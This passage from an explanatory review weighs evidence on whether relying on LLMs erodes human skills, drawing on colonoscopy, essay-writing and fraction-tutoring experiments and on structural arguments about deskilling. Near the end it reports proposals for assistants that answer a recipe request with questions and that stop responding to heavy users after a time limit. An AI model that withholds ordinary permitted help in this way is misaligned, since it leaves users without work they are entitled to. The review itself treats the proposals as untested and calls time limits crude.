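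The decline that Cash and colleagues mention comes from four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The drop is large enough to matter to patients. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and according to the review, the season or the mix of patients may have changed.

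A Japanese-led group followed doctors for longer and seems to have found the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a study at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had the software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. In an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Sinonquel calls it "a reassuring signal". Like the Polish study, it was observational, so it doesn't disprove the Polish result, but together they make it hard to claim that experts reliably lose their skills when they work with AI.

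Experience may be part of the explanation, since less practised doctors might learn to spot growths faster by seeing what the software marks. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) examined both effects in a prospective trial among doctors with different levels of experience. Studies limited to experts, like the Polish one, reveal little about how beginners learn.

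### Minutes or months

Most of the experiments on LLMs ended too soon to detect a lasting loss. Kumar and colleagues waited a minute before testing people. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours, let alone days. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz in the same session as the tasks. A person who has just lost access to GPT-5 may be annoyed or slow to get going, and may recover later that day.

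A few studies go further. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting deficits in performance. However, the trial measured how much knowledge they retained, not how well they could write or reason.

*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes a much larger analysis, covering ten years and 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts its exercises to each student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them. They later did worse on supervised test questions, and the decline lasted. This is the most direct sign so far that the harm can outlast a single session, though the analysis did not assign students to use ChatGPT, and again they seem to have learned less rather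 than lost what they knew.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any restriction on AI. Yao linked its users to the entry lists of two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the competitions admitting people who use AI alongside their own practice and shutting out people who use it instead of practising. Because users chose how to practise, the data can't show how those shut out would have done without AI.

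It is harder to find long-term evidence that using an LLM makes adults who already write well worse at writing. Diel and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that researchers had not yet investigated the long-term effects of relying on chatbots for mental work. A month later Jolakoski and colleagues wrote that early studies of AI "do not establish persistent decline after assistance is removed". The tutor data and Barcaui's trial are exceptions to Diel and colleagues' conclusion, but they are little evidence against Jolakoski and colleagues' statement, because students who never learned something have not declined.

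## How the comment is cited, and what deliberate use could mean

Researchers who cite Heersmink's comment have used it to state a worry or, like Kelly and Burkell, to describe how people can divide work with an LLM. They have not used it as evidence that LLMs have damaged anyone's skills, which is fair because Heersmink warned that this could happen and did not show that it had.

Kumar and colleagues cite the comment four times in their paper on creativity. They cite it when they write that the effects of generative AI on cognition "may be polarizing", meaning that AI could make people's creative work more alike or help them to grow. They cite it again, along with another paper, when they contrast fears of declining creative ability with optimism that well-designed tools could enhance it. They add that the evidence to settle the question is lacking. It isn't clear which of the two papers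 they credit with the optimism, but Heersmink expresses none in his abstract. Later they cite the comment for concerns about "cognitive decline with repeated AI use" and for the hope that AI systems will enrich human thought.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite the comment twice in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, among the concerns that motivate their study. For evidence, they point to randomised trials in which students did worse once they no longer had the AI tools. Their paper is a protocol, a plan published before there are results. It describes an experiment with 160 students at a German university. Half would write an analytical essay with GPT-4, using it however they liked, and half would write one with a plain text editor. The researchers would track the students' pupils and the blood flow in their brains as signs of mental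 effort.

Chen and colleagues chose this design because a test without the tool shows what people learned but not how they worked. The design addresses the first step in the reasoning behind Heersmink's warning, that the LLM does work the person would otherwise have done. It can't show whether anyone's writing suffers later, because participants aren't tested afterwards without the tool.

Both papers describe a broader danger than the loss of particular skills. Chen and colleagues write about the erosion of human cognition, and Kumar and colleagues write about cognitive decline. Someone who knew the comment only from these papers might think it was about general mental capacity.

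The RTÉ article follows its account of Heersmink's warning with practical advice from other people. Orla Shiels, a professor at Trinity College Dublin, thinks universities should embrace AI while setting clear policies on how students may use and acknowledge it. The article's own advice is to set norms and guidelines on responsible use. Heersmink proposes no such rules in his abstract, where he goes no further than demanding that we "decide whether this is what we want".

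Deliberate use, in which people choose which parts of a task to do themselves, is the obvious compromise between giving up LLMs for some kinds of work and accepting the loss. Two teams each tested a version of it in 2026, though neither cites Heersmink.

### Taking a position before asking the LLM

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, tested two opposite ways of writing with AI. They recruited 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers online and had them write a short essay unaided, as a baseline. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of three groups to write another essay of 300 to 500 words. The topic was either whether to ban private cars from city centres or whether to move to a four-day week.

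The outline-first group could not open the AI, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, until they had submitted their own position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement, judge which side was better supported and write the final text in their own words. The copying group was told to let the AI produce the arguments and paragraphs and to change as little as possible. The no-AI group wrote alone. Fifteen to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI, and two raters who did not know who was in which group scored the reasoning from 1 to 7.

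Among the 659 people in the main analysis, the copying group scored 0.38 points lower than the no-AI group (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59), a small effect (*d* = −0.28). The outline-first group scored 0.21 points higher than the no-AI group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The copying group also covered a narrower range of ideas, though its essays were no less original.

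The copying group's unaided essays also scored 0.49 points lower than its baseline essays, while the no-AI group's scores hardly changed (−0.02). Because the no-AI group did not improve, missed practice is a less convincing explanation here than in the experiments on fractions and code. It is still possible, because tiredness could have cancelled out any benefit the no-AI group got from writing a full essay in the first round. Liu, Guo and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a warm-up advantage. Ruling it out would have required a fourth group that spent the first round on an unrelated task.

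The result is probably not a loss of skill either, since people do not forget how to argue in 15 minutes. The copying group spent as long on the unaided essay as the others, but its members may have kept thinking as shallowly as the first task required, or reused a template the AI had just given them. Liu, Guo and colleagues make a similar point and decline to call their result deskilling.

They did not preregister the experiment, although they had chosen the main comparison in an internal plan before analysing the data. They dropped 241 people, including 69 in the no-AI group whose writing looked to them like an AI's, a subjective judgement they made about that group only. But the gap was still 0.38 points when they put back the people dropped only for this reason, and 0.39 when they analysed all 900 with estimates for the missing scores.

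Why the outline-first group did better than the copying group is less clear. Its members came up with their own ideas, compared them with the AI's, revised more and worked about a minute longer, and any of these could explain the difference. Liu, Guo and colleagues mention the well-established finding that people remember things better when they generate them themselves, but don't claim to have shown that this was the cause.

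Both sets of instructions were also extreme. Most people don't adopt AI text wholesale on command, and few would keep themselves from using ChatGPT until they had written an outline. The difference could be smaller or absent in ordinary use.

Still, the outline-first routine took only about a minute of extra work, and the essays this group wrote with AI scored 0.78 points higher for reasoning than the copying group's. These writers did not have to accept a worse essay now to do better alone later. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that teachers could ask students to commit to a position before opening the AI, have them mark where they disagree with it, or grade the revision instead of the finished product. They want a field study with repeated use and delayed tests before anyone concludes that their particular lock belongs in classrooms.

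The order of work may also help explain why coaching did badly in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. In the test of creative uses, GPT-4o's prompts began five seconds after the object appeared, so the AI had shaped participants' search for ideas before they had many of their own. The outline-first group had settled on its ideas before it saw any of the AI's. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied only the timing.

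### Telling people what they have handed over

The outline lock left people no choice about when to start thinking. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would make better choices for themselves if they could see what they were handing over. In their preregistered experiment in August 2026, 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. Four of the five groups had an LLM assistant during practice. By default, it explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the full answer only on request.

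Two of these groups received what Maier and colleagues call metacognitive feedback, which helps people think about their own thinking. After each practice problem, they read a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding. The note did not include any instruction to ask for less help.

Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding people with points, which were not worth any money. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no AI or had asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

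| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The two groups with feedback averaged about 66 percent on the test, compared with about 60 percent for the two AI groups without it. Feedback therefore brought people back to roughly the level of the group that had practised without AI, but not clearly above it.

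This evidence is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained *p* values of 0.026 and 0.030. This choice was legitimate because they had preregistered it, but with the more usual two-sided tests, both results would have been just short of significance. Participants also took the unaided test straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

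It is also unclear why the scores rose. On average, people with feedback asked for the full answer to fewer of the nine problems, but the difference was less than half a problem. That seems a small change to produce a gain of five or six points, although it may have been concentrated among the minority who asked for full answers at all. People with feedback also did not predict their test scores more accurately, which they should have done if feedback had made them better judges of their own understanding.

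People with feedback did repeat requests less often. After getting one full answer, they asked for the next one 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without feedback.

The reward had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. It mainly discouraged people from using the assistant, and they reported more mental effort than people who got feedback. Getting people to use AI less may therefore do little to protect a skill unless it also changes what they use it for.

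Access to the assistant did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment, although Liu, Christian and colleagues had found a drop on similar problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant's default explains the difference. Fewer than 40 percent of their AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas most AI users in one of the earlier experiments had mainly wanted answers. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimated effect of access is so imprecise (odds ratio 0.80, 0.42 to 1.51) that the loss could still be considerable.

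Maier and colleagues recommend that assistants for learning show people what they are handing over and give complete answers only when asked. They also want useful kinds of help to be easy to access, such as a button that checks the user's own attempt. They would not apply all of this everywhere, since someone who just wants an email drafted or a tax return filled in should get that done.

That distinction is sensible, but many tasks fall on both sides of it. A trainee lawyer who asks for a contract clause needs the clause by five o'clock and also needs to learn how to write one. A designer cannot decide which matters more, and the trainee and the law firm may well disagree.

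### Why willpower may not be enough

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman doubts that individuals can solve the problem by resolving to use AI well. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Ferdman argues that people develop and exercise their capacities in response to their social and material surroundings. If those surroundings no longer require a capacity, it weakens, and people then come to value it less. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, summarise the article as a case for protecting core human capacities, including those for knowledge, creativity and social life, which people build through habit and through control over what they do.

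An office worker might sincerely want to write every report without an LLM. But if colleagues all use one and the manager sets deadlines to match, doing so means working late or falling behind. Few people would keep it up for years, and it would be odd to blame those who gave in.

If Ferdman is right, Heersmink's demand that we decide becomes more urgent and harder to meet. People who have already lost a skill may no longer care much about it, so they would be poor judges of whether it was worth keeping. Individual users also could not make the decision alone, because changing their surroundings would take schools, employers and governments.

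The essay experiment offers some support for this view. The software made the outline-first group think before they could ask the AI, so they did not have to rely on willpower. As a result, 77.5 percent of them submitted an acceptable outline before using the AI, compared with 3.6 percent of the copying group, whose screen had no outline step. The comparison exaggerates the software's effect, though, because the copying group had also been told to copy.

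Another reason to doubt willpower is that people may not notice when they need it. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 589 people, mostly Chinese university students, in three waves. Two of the authors also worked on the essay experiment. Letting AI do one's core thinking and using it to develop one's own ideas were equally correlated with reported immediate benefits (0.22 in each case). But letting AI do the thinking was also associated with lower motivation and a poorer opinion of one's own abilities.

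Monitoring one's own thinking seemed to help only in part. Letting AI do the thinking was less strongly linked to deferring to its judgement among respondents who monitored their thinking closely (a coefficient of 0.21) than among those who did so least (0.48). But its link with low motivation was no weaker among the close monitors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that tools may have to change as well as users, though their data were entirely self-reported and can't establish cause and effect.

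The fraction experiment is less favourable to Ferdman. The feedback left every option open, and people still asked for fewer full answers, so individuals can apparently change their behaviour when they have the right information. Ferdman could rightly reply that the feedback was also a change in surroundings, because the designers supplied it. But it is a much gentler change than a lock, and it works only through the user's own choices.

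People with the same assistant also used it very differently. Most of the AI-only group never asked for a full answer, while others asked repeatedly. Across the AI groups, people who were confident with fractions, or who generally enjoyed hard thinking, asked for fewer full answers. An account based only on people's immediate surroundings can't explain these differences. Ferdman's could, if the confidence and enjoyment came from earlier schooling, but we can't tell from either experiment whether they did.

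Neither experiment tested willpower by itself. To do that, researchers would have to advise one group to think before asking the AI, make another group do so, and see whether the advice stopped working over several months. Nor did either experiment recreate the pressures that make Ferdman's argument persuasive, such as a workload set on the assumption that everyone uses AI. A lock is also easy to get around outside an experiment, because a student who can't open one chatbot can usually open another.

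Chalkidis and Søgaard think that AI companies have little commercial reason to help, because a tool that demands more of its users, or sends them away, earns less. Researchers have not put much pressure on the companies either. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will have missed some, but hardly enough to make such papers common.

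Chalkidis and Søgaard propose assistants that ask the user questions instead of delivering long answers at once, along with public information campaigns and regulation. In one example, an assistant instructed to protect the user's thinking responds to a recipe request by asking questions. The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the effects of these measures. Kumar and colleagues' results with coaching are a reason to test the measures before adopting them.

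For heavy users they would go further and enforce time limits, after which the assistant stops responding. They are concerned here with addiction as well as deskilling, and a limit might work better against addiction. It is a crude way to protect a skill because it applies regardless of how people use the assistant.
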